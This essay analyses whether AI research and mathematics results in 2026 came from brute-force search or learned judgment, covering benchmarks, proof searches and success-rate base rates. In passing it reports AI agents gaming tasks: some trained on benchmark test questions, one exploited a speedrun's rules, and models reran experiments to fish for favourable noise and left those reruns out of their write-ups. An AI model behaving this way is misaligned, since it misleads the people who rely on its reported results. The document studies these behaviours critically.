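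Many of the solutions were also hard to read because they handled routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the most difficult ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. On a probability problem, two systems relied on lemmas that did not appear in the sources they cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of these lemmas. Such errors take a lot of work to find because a referee has to follow the hardest part of the argument and then read the references.

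These were public models from May 2026, and newer ones are considerably stronger. Formal proofs can also replace part of the referees' work. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, with Lean certificates for all ten.

### Research taste

In experimental fields, a trial can cost far more than a referee's time. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests of AI-run model development, lists a pre-training task that uses 18,432 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time per run. At $2 an hour, one run would cost about $37,000 and a thousand would cost about $37 million. Each result would still contain some noise.

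Researchers call the ability to choose worthwhile experiments "research taste". In search terms, it is a value function that estimates, before an experiment is run, how likely it is to produce useful results. Research taste also includes judging when to abandon an approach and how much evidence is enough.

Suppose one in fifty possible experiments would work, but an experienced researcher can pick experiments that work one time in ten. The researcher then needs ten experiments on average instead of fifty. If each costs $10,000, the researcher's judgment saves $400,000. If each costs $1, it saves $40, which may not pay for the time spent thinking. Cheap computing therefore makes judgment less valuable when experiments run on a computer. It has much less effect when they require growing cells or recruiting patients.

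### Random search as a baseline

Machine-learning researchers have often overestimated how much guidance helps. Before training a network, they choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. For years many used grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that trying random combinations found equally good or better models with much less computation.

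Usually only a few settings matter, and they differ from problem to problem. With nine runs and two settings, grid search tries three values of each, while random search tries nine. If only one setting matters, six of the grid's nine runs are wasted.

A random search of 60 combinations of settings has a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 5%, however many settings there are. Reaching the best 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs, so random search is a strong baseline when good answers are common but a poor method when they are rare.

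The same thing happened with architecture search, in which a program designs a neural network. In 2016, Zoph and Le trained a network to propose designs and tested 12,800 of them, using up to 800 processors at once. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar found that random search, with weak candidates stopped early, did at least as well as a leading guided method on two standard benchmarks. A likely reason is that people had already put most of the useful knowledge into the search by restricting it to sensible designs.

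### Automated experiment loops

Language-model agents now run such searches on training code. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, an agent changes the code for a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes and checks the result. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes one run in which the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together. Those changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by about 11%.

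Only about 3% of the changes were useful. That rate is workable at one trial every four minutes, but the same number of runs on OpenRSI's pre-training task would cost about $26 million. The agent's training had also given it some idea of which code changes might help, so its choices weren't random.

Tasks with a clear score also encourage cheating. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asks agents to improve small language models within a fixed time. According to *ImportAI 449*, the best agent raised the models' score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while human teams had reached 51.1% with the same models. Some agents had trained on the test questions. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a record for training an image classifier quickly but also exploited the task's rules.

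### Two tests of automated research

Improving a fixed score is only part of research. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The human method, called SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access. Owen and Bye put Sol's score at 35% on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for slower training and leaving out improvements outside the task. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

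When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. These extra runs made the evidence worse, because the models used them to search for favourable noise. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the final write-ups included little or nothing about them.

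The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither matched its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the method works. So in addition to having poor ideas, the models had trouble carrying out a good one and judging whether an early failure counted against it.

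The test covered a single method, so other discoveries might be easier or harder to match. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less defined task. They asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers within six days. It had $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus processors for experiments. The original authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both.

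Kirgis and colleagues chose this arrangement because ordinary peer review is a noisy check. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits twenty such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. The authors in this experiment knew that AI had written the papers, which could have biased them, but they also knew the questions very well.

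The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled the human authors' own. But they rejected these ideas based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. In search terms, they had a reasonable policy for proposing ideas but a poor value function for judging them.

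Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced nearly all the same failures.

AI companies describe their own experience more favourably. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental research. That percentage doesn't measure how much each decision matters, and a few human choices could still determine which projects are worth doing. The evidence may also date quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

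### Does ease of checking decide what AI learns?

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the result. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

Wei listed five conditions that make a task easy to check: people agree on what counts as a good answer, each check is fast, many checks can run at once, the results contain little noise, and the score distinguishes better answers from worse ones. When a task meets these conditions, training can generate many attempts and reinforce the best, as GRPO does with maths problems. Speeding up the training of a small network meets them fairly well. Kirgis and colleagues' research questions meet almost none of them, and the results on the two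 kinds of task differ as one would expect from Wei's argument.

However, the record of AI progress is a biased test of this idea. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. They tested models on Epoch AI's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a person. The best models scored 65% on average. Abilities learned on tasks with good checks may therefore carry over to tasks without them, though less reliably.

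Preparation can also make a task easier to check. Wei noted that once someone has written an answer key or a good set of tests, checking each further attempt takes very little effort. But the quality of the answer key or tests limits what a model learns, because training on a check with loopholes also rewards the model for using them.

### Learned judges and simulators

AI may also be able to reduce the work of checking answers, and in two projects the AI judge was better than the AI researcher it was judging. Aletheia's automatic check was often wrong, but it reduced the number of answers graders had to check from 700 to 212. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that human reviewers later made, and never recommended acceptance. The research agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

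Simulators and small-scale experiments can replace some expensive trials in the same way. Autoresearch uses a few minutes of training to estimate what a change would do in a longer run. This works as long as changes that help a small model also help a large one.

The opposing argument is that a search will find errors in the judge or simulator, as it does when it over-optimises against a learned evaluator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolutionary search for ways to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some solutions applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero. These solutions received perfect scores, although the landings would probably have killed the pilot.

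A cheap judge is safer as a first filter, with a more expensive check for the answers that pass. In the opening example, a filter with a 5% error rate cuts the number of expert reviews for each right answer from 100 to about six. If the model learns to exploit the filter and the error rate rises to 50%, that number rises to about 50. Experts would soon notice, because only 2% of the answers they review would be right, down from 17%. But if the expensive check is a clinical trial, the search could exploit the filter for years before anyone found out.

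## Were the open mathematical problems solved in 2026 found by brute force?

Mathematics should suit brute force better than most research, because Lean can reject a wrong proof using almost no compute. In 2026, AI systems disproved the Jacobian conjecture, solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with hundreds of less famous results. The companies behind these systems have published enough about some of the searches to show roughly how much trial and error they involved.

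### What would count as evidence

The most useful figure for judging whether a result came from brute force is the number of attempts, including failures, relative to the size of the search space. FunSearch needed about a million attempts to find its cap set, so it clearly relied heavily on trying many candidates. Suppose another search finds the only solution among 10^12 candidates after a thousand attempts. Blind search would have a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding that quickly, so knowledge must have narrowed the search, even if the program had no value function.

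Whether a solution counts as brute force also depends on the compute used per attempt and the kind of solution. A model can try and drop hundreds of ideas in one long attempt. Trying many numbers can turn up a counterexample, but nobody can prove a statement about every dimension by checking dimensions one at a time. A model might still write thousands of bad proofs of such a statement before it writes a good one.

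### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, such a map also sends distant points to different places, and another polynomial map can undo it.

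In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a very casual post on X. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy)

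2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this in a few minutes, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) formally verified it on the day of the announcement in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

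Finding the map is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao gives 1,299). He compared the number of equations with the 120 coefficients of a general polynomial of degree seven. The map consists of three polynomials, so 360 is a fairer figure, but it is still far smaller than the number of equations. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

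The size of the search space is also evidence against brute force. When the three formulas are multiplied out, only 16 of the 360 coefficients are nonzero, and all 16 are whole numbers between −3 and 12. Even if a searcher knew in advance that 16 nonzero coefficients were enough and that they could all be whole numbers from −12 to 12, there would still be about 3 × 10^49 maps to try. At a billion maps per second, that would take about 10^33 years.

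Many simple maps satisfy all the equations. For example, the map from (x, y, z) to (x, y + x^2, z) has a Jacobian determinant of 1. A program could generate endless solutions by composing maps like this one, but they could all be undone, so none would be a counterexample. Tao's count shows that solutions are rare among polynomials in general, but it does not rule out a successful search through a well-chosen family of maps.

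After the announcement, mathematicians found a geometric explanation that suggests what such a family might look like. It starts from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and different pairs can give the same cubic. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into such a pair in three ways, with t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3 as the linear polynomial.

The multiplication map never sends two neighbouring pairs to the same cubic, however, as long as the two factors share no root and neither is rescaled to offset the other. For example, if the linear factor has its root at 1 and the quadratic has roots at 2 and 3, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so the root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor. The map does send some distant pairs to the same cubic, which contradicts the conjecture.

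Turning this into a counterexample takes two more conditions, because a pair has five coefficients and a cubic has four. The first sets a quantity called the resultant equal to 1, which keeps the factors from sharing a root and fixes their relative scale. The second fixes one linear combination of the cubic's coefficients, which leaves three dimensions on each side. The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, so the set of allowed pairs must be ordinary space in different coordinates. Up to symmetry there are three kinds of linear condition, and one of them works. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

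A searcher who began with multiplication would therefore have had three cases to check instead of 10^49. Noticing the colours of the squares simplifies the domino problem in the same way. But people worked this out afterwards, and Fable may have taken another route. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Fable could not have tried 10^49 cases blindly, but it could have reasoned towards a structure like this one or tested many maps from a family it judged promising.

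### The unit distance problem

Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. No single arrangement can refute a claim about growth, so a program that shuffled points around could not have disproved the conjecture even if it had found a record arrangement for 50 points. The disproof needed a method of building larger and larger arrangements, and a proof that the number of pairs one unit apart grows faster than Erdős conjectured.

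According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved on its result within weeks. OpenAI has since listed five papers that build on the disproof, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, for real numbers. Such quick reuse in other problems suggests that the disproof contained a general idea, although a lucky find can also lead to new work.

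eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor tailored to search through proof strategies. OpenAI had run it on "a collection of Erdős problems", and this problem was one it solved. The result therefore came from multiple attempts, but they were spread over different problems.

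### Ten results in August

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results, all on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the public price of its Sol model. That averages about $200 per result. The programmer Willison (2026) read the $2,000 as the cost of each result, but OpenAI's wording gives it as the total.

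Several of the ten results could not be proved by checking cases, no matter how many. One gives, for every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centroid is the only grid point inside it. Another constructs a group without a property called soficity, which settled a central question in group theory. OpenAI's model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

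OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried, as Willison pointed out. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of about 2%. If the rumour is right and each failure cost as much as each success, OpenAI spent about $100,000, or $10,000 per published result. But OpenAI called the ten "a selection", so the model may have solved others.

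### 372 results in October

OpenAI disclosed more with its next release, on October 6, which contained 722 papers in 372 groups. The company had begun training a new internal model on August 28, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by September 21. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

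OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used as much compute as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. ChatGPT Pro is the company's most expensive consumer service. OpenAI told reporters that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 results. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

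About 234 of the problems posed, or 6%, were fully solved, and results of all kinds came to 9%. AlphaProof Nexus and h1 had each settled about 3% of the open problems they tried, though they used weaker models and tried different problems. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failure cost the same, the cost per result, including failures, was between about $1,100 and $11,000.

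A success rate of 9% is far too high for blind trial. If the model made one attempt at each problem, its average chance of producing a result was 9%. The average must have been at least as high among the problems where it succeeded, because problems with better odds are more likely to be among them. The phrase "a single prompt" does not rule out earlier attempts that failed. But even with ten attempts at every problem, the average chance per attempt would have to be about 1% or higher.

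Each attempt was long, however. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens, enough for a model to try and abandon many ideas. Most of the search may have happened within each attempt, as it does in R1's chains of reasoning.

At most 21% of the October results, the share that were counterexamples, could have come from brute force in its older sense of enumerating objects until one fits, and probably far fewer did. The Jacobian map is also a counterexample, but it could never have been found by enumeration.

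### A search that reported its failures

In August, Anthropic published a much fuller record of a smaller search. The search concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line. Before August, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic says an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

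Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and in the second session Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

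The transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* covers three and a half hours of work by one of these subagents. The coordinating Claude had told it to develop a particular idea for limiting how many zeros can lie off the line. The subagent found that this led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested and obtained a bound. The judgment to change course came from the model, since no separate value function guided it.

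The 650 failed attempts were far too few for a brute-force search of the possibilities. Claude's result combines work by Aryan, a series of papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, and a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. If the relevant literature held 10,000 papers, there would be about 170 billion ways to choose three of them, and choosing the right three would be only the start of a proof.

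### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose this question as one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that a breakdown is possible when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

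OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search in some detail. The table compares it with the average October result, the zeta bound and a related result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

| Result | Agents | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average October result | Usually 1 | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute | 1–20 million (estimate) |
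| Zeta bound | About 60 in the second session | 1.5 days for the second session | 31 million over both sessions |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not stated |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion |

OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. That average is within the estimated range for a single October result, so the effort was roughly equivalent to 10,000 October runs on one problem.

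The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and people at OpenAI kept redirecting them, so these were not independent runs. At the start, the team gave some groups the versions of the problem that require proving flows stay smooth, and others the versions that require proving a breakdown. Then about 100 agents unexpectedly solved the Euler problem. The team decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

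This was value-guided search on a very large scale, and people and Codex did part of the evaluating. FunSearch uses an automatic score, but OpenAI's team had to judge whether progress on one problem made another more promising. We can't tell from the published figures whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, because OpenAI describes only one successful run.

Outside information also affected the choice of problem, because OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumours turned out to be about a version of the Euler problem that includes an external force, which Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved. They had worked on it for almost a year with a lot of help from Claude and Codex, according to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

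Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The company thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. If such data did help, some of the judgment in the model's policy came from two people working on a closely related problem.

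### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it to a wider family of functions. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified that the code proves the original hypothesis.

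Alpöge guided the search much more closely than Sumner had. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes's contrast in *Quanta* between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. According to Alpöge's own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started from a simpler mathematical setting and steered the search towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

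The proof may be long because it uses brute force, as the Pythagorean triples proof did to cover about a million separate cases, or because it has to build up in Lean the theory it relies on. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so much of the code could be established mathematics that has been formalized. How much of it is new will become clear only as people work through it, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects to take years. Tao places the result at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

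Even when people understand the proof, they can't tell from it how many failed attempts came before it. Its length doesn't show this either, because a search can discard any number of attempts along the way.

### Volume, recombination or judgment

The number of problems OpenAI tried explains the length of its lists better than it explains any single result. The October model got nowhere on more than 90% of its problems, and with 400 problems instead of 4,000 the list would probably have been about a tenth as long. TheHigherGeometer thought the rumoured 2% success rate made the August results much less impressive than if OpenAI had given its model one famous problem and the model had made a major advance. This is a fair objection to how OpenAI presented the results, since a company that tries 500 problems can decide afterwards which ones to announce, but it is much less relevant to how the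 model solved any one of them.

Making many attempts works especially well on neglected problems, as in Aletheia's sweep of the Erdős problems. Mathematicians had probably neglected some of the October problems too, but not others. Leech and colleagues count 90 solutions among 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were certainly not neglected, since they had large prizes and mathematicians had worked on them for generations.

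A second explanation is that the models combine known techniques on a scale no person can match. The zeta bound fits this best, because Anthropic describes the result as a combination of earlier papers. Its mathematicians saw the novelty mainly in one step, where Claude treated the zeros on and off the line in a single inequality. Nuccio's remark about 50 years of number theory suggests that the Riemann proof also relies heavily on existing work.

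The October release included a 199-page proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a thin sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They quote one commentator who found "nothing much" original in it. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result", of a kind that nobody had imagined proving without the Riemann hypothesis itself. Both could be right, because a proof can use familiar methods and still reach a result that experts thought was out of range. This was also one of the few October results that did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours of compute.

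Recombination still requires judgment. There are 170 billion ways to choose three papers, so a model that combined them at random would almost never produce anything useful. In the single-agent results, the model selected combinations worth trying based on its training and what it learned during the attempt. The October results are the strongest evidence for learned judgment inside the policy, because there are hundreds of them and most came from one agent working alone. The unit distance disproof is also consistent with this, since the model had to bring in ideas from a distant field.

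The two most famous results are weaker evidence that the models used their own judgment, because people decided where OpenAI's 10,000 agents should work and Alpöge spent months steering Claude towards the Riemann proof. The Jacobian counterexample is hard to classify. Finding it required narrowing an enormous search space, and either Fable's reasoning or a well-chosen family of maps could have done that.

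Part of what looks like judgment could also be memory. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature may match a question in one field to a lemma from another that answers it, leaving little to search for. Newell and Simon would have counted this as a good generator. Judgment and memory both reduce the number of attempts needed, so the distinction doesn't matter when deciding how much compute to buy.

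The most direct way to tell whether success comes from more attempts or better judgment would be to give an older and a newer model the same problems and the same compute. The rise in OpenAI's totals from ten in August to 372 in October suggests that the newer model was much better, but the company also changed the problems and probably tried many more of them. AlphaProof Nexus includes a small comparison of this kind, in which its basic agent succeeded with Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with smaller Gemini models.

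## What do base rates imply for progress in AI capabilities?

OpenAI's model got a result on about 9% of the open problems it tried in October 2026. Someone giving it another 1,000 problems might therefore expect about 90 results. This is a base-rate argument, which applies the rate at which something happened in comparable cases to new ones.

The base rate for AI progress depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, and 3% on a set of important open problems. A forecaster predicting how Astra will do on a new problem must first decide which group the problem belongs to, and that decision matters more than any later calculation.

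Unreported failures can badly distort a base rate. A company that announces ten solutions had a success rate of 20% if it tried 50 problems, but only 0.2% if it tried 5,000.

Both weaknesses can affect even a carefully kept public record. Epoch AI logs every change to FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved problems. In March 2026 it removed a problem that AI had solved, because no solution would have been worth publishing. In July it removed two likely failures, because the programs that checked the answers might have missed correct ones. The site has not shown failed AI attempts since June. In September Epoch created a "human + AI" label for problems that people had solved by directing a model. It had previously counted these as human solutions, but now suggested counting them as AI solutions where an analysis allows only two categories. Each decision is reasonable, but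 together they mean that success rates from February and October measure different things.

### Tao's criticisms of the evidence

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*), so outsiders can't work out a success rate. He also pointed out that companies often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. It is often unclear how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature it was trained on.

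Adamczewski and Bloom added that different models rarely try the same problems. Without that comparison, nobody can tell when AI first became able to prove a result. A model released a year earlier might have proved it if someone had given it the problem.

Publishing the failures within a project does not remove the reporting bias caused by projects that are never published. Anthropic disclosed the 650 failed ideas behind its zeta bound, but it might not have written up the project if the second session had failed too.

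### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to avoid these faults. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the public database of Erdős problems. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he picked 65 that seemed hardest and most interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The test contains 68 Lean conjectures covering these 65 problems. One problem became three conjectures because its answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each value needed its own statement.

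A model solves a conjecture by proving or disproving it in Lean. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, without human help and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

Checking examples could not have established either of Astra's two results. The first concerns infinite networks of points, coloured so that connected points have different colours, in which every finite part needs only two colours once a few connections are removed. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few removals each part required. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of removals grows slowly enough with the size of the part. The second result concerns the sums of pairs from any n whole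 numbers. Astra proved that the number of distinct primes that divide at least one of these sums grows faster than log n, which is more than Erdős could prove.

At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000. But that rate is based on only two successes, so the true rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%, which would put the cost between about $3,000 and $80,000.

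The test also underpriced Astra. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the harness used Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that had cost at most $300, which excluded a $405 disproof of Erdős problem 1.

That problem, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and the largest is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had got the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes.

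### What the extra attempts added

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra many more times, with larger budgets and varying setups. Counting every attempt, it solved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (colouring networks) | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 (distinct sums) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
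| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 attempts, two to five for each. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The fourteen successful attempts together cost only about $4,600, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts. Someone who saw only the successes would have estimated the cost of a solution at about $330.

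The successes were also spread very unevenly across the conjectures. About 7% of attempts succeeded. If every conjecture had a 7% chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts at one of them would be less than one in five million. Astra could solve two of the conjectures almost every time and three some of the time. Its chance of solving the rest is unknown, and may be zero. The 3% score is an average over these groups and describes hardly any individual conjecture.

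### Success rates side by side

The table lists the main success rates on research problems for which the number of problems tried is known, at least roughly.

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's sweep | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 5 apparently new | 0.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems | 9 | 3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 important conjectures | 2 | 3% |
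| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 236 statements listed as open | 8 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 open problems | 372, some only in part | 9% |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 conjectures about number sequences | 147 | 30% |
| First Proof, best system | 10 problems with unpublished solutions | 6 | 60% |

The average of the seven rates is about 16%. Pooling all the problems gives 9%, but only because OpenAI's 4,000 problems outnumber the rest. Neither figure is useful for prediction, because future problems won't be drawn at random from this mixture.

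Even the three rates of 3% have little in common. AlphaProof Nexus tried whatever Erdős statements volunteers had already written in Lean, including parts and variants of the same problem. Its nine solved statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. Bloom chose his conjectures for their importance, and most had already received a lot of attention, so a 3% rate on his list is a much greater achievement.

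The rates are even more misleading when read as a trend. Aletheia's 0.7% comes from December 2025, First Proof's 60% from models available in May 2026, OEIS Open's 30% from August and Astra's 3% from September. A reader who took them in that order could conclude that AI mathematics peaked in the spring, but the models kept improving.

Solving open problems also changes the group, because solved problems leave it. Suppose a list has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. One model solves all the easy ones, a rate of 50%. Its successor can try only the hard ones and solves five, a rate of 10%, even though it is the better model. Bloom made his selection after AI had solved several well-known Erdős problems, so his list leaves out some of the problems that would have been easiest for Astra.

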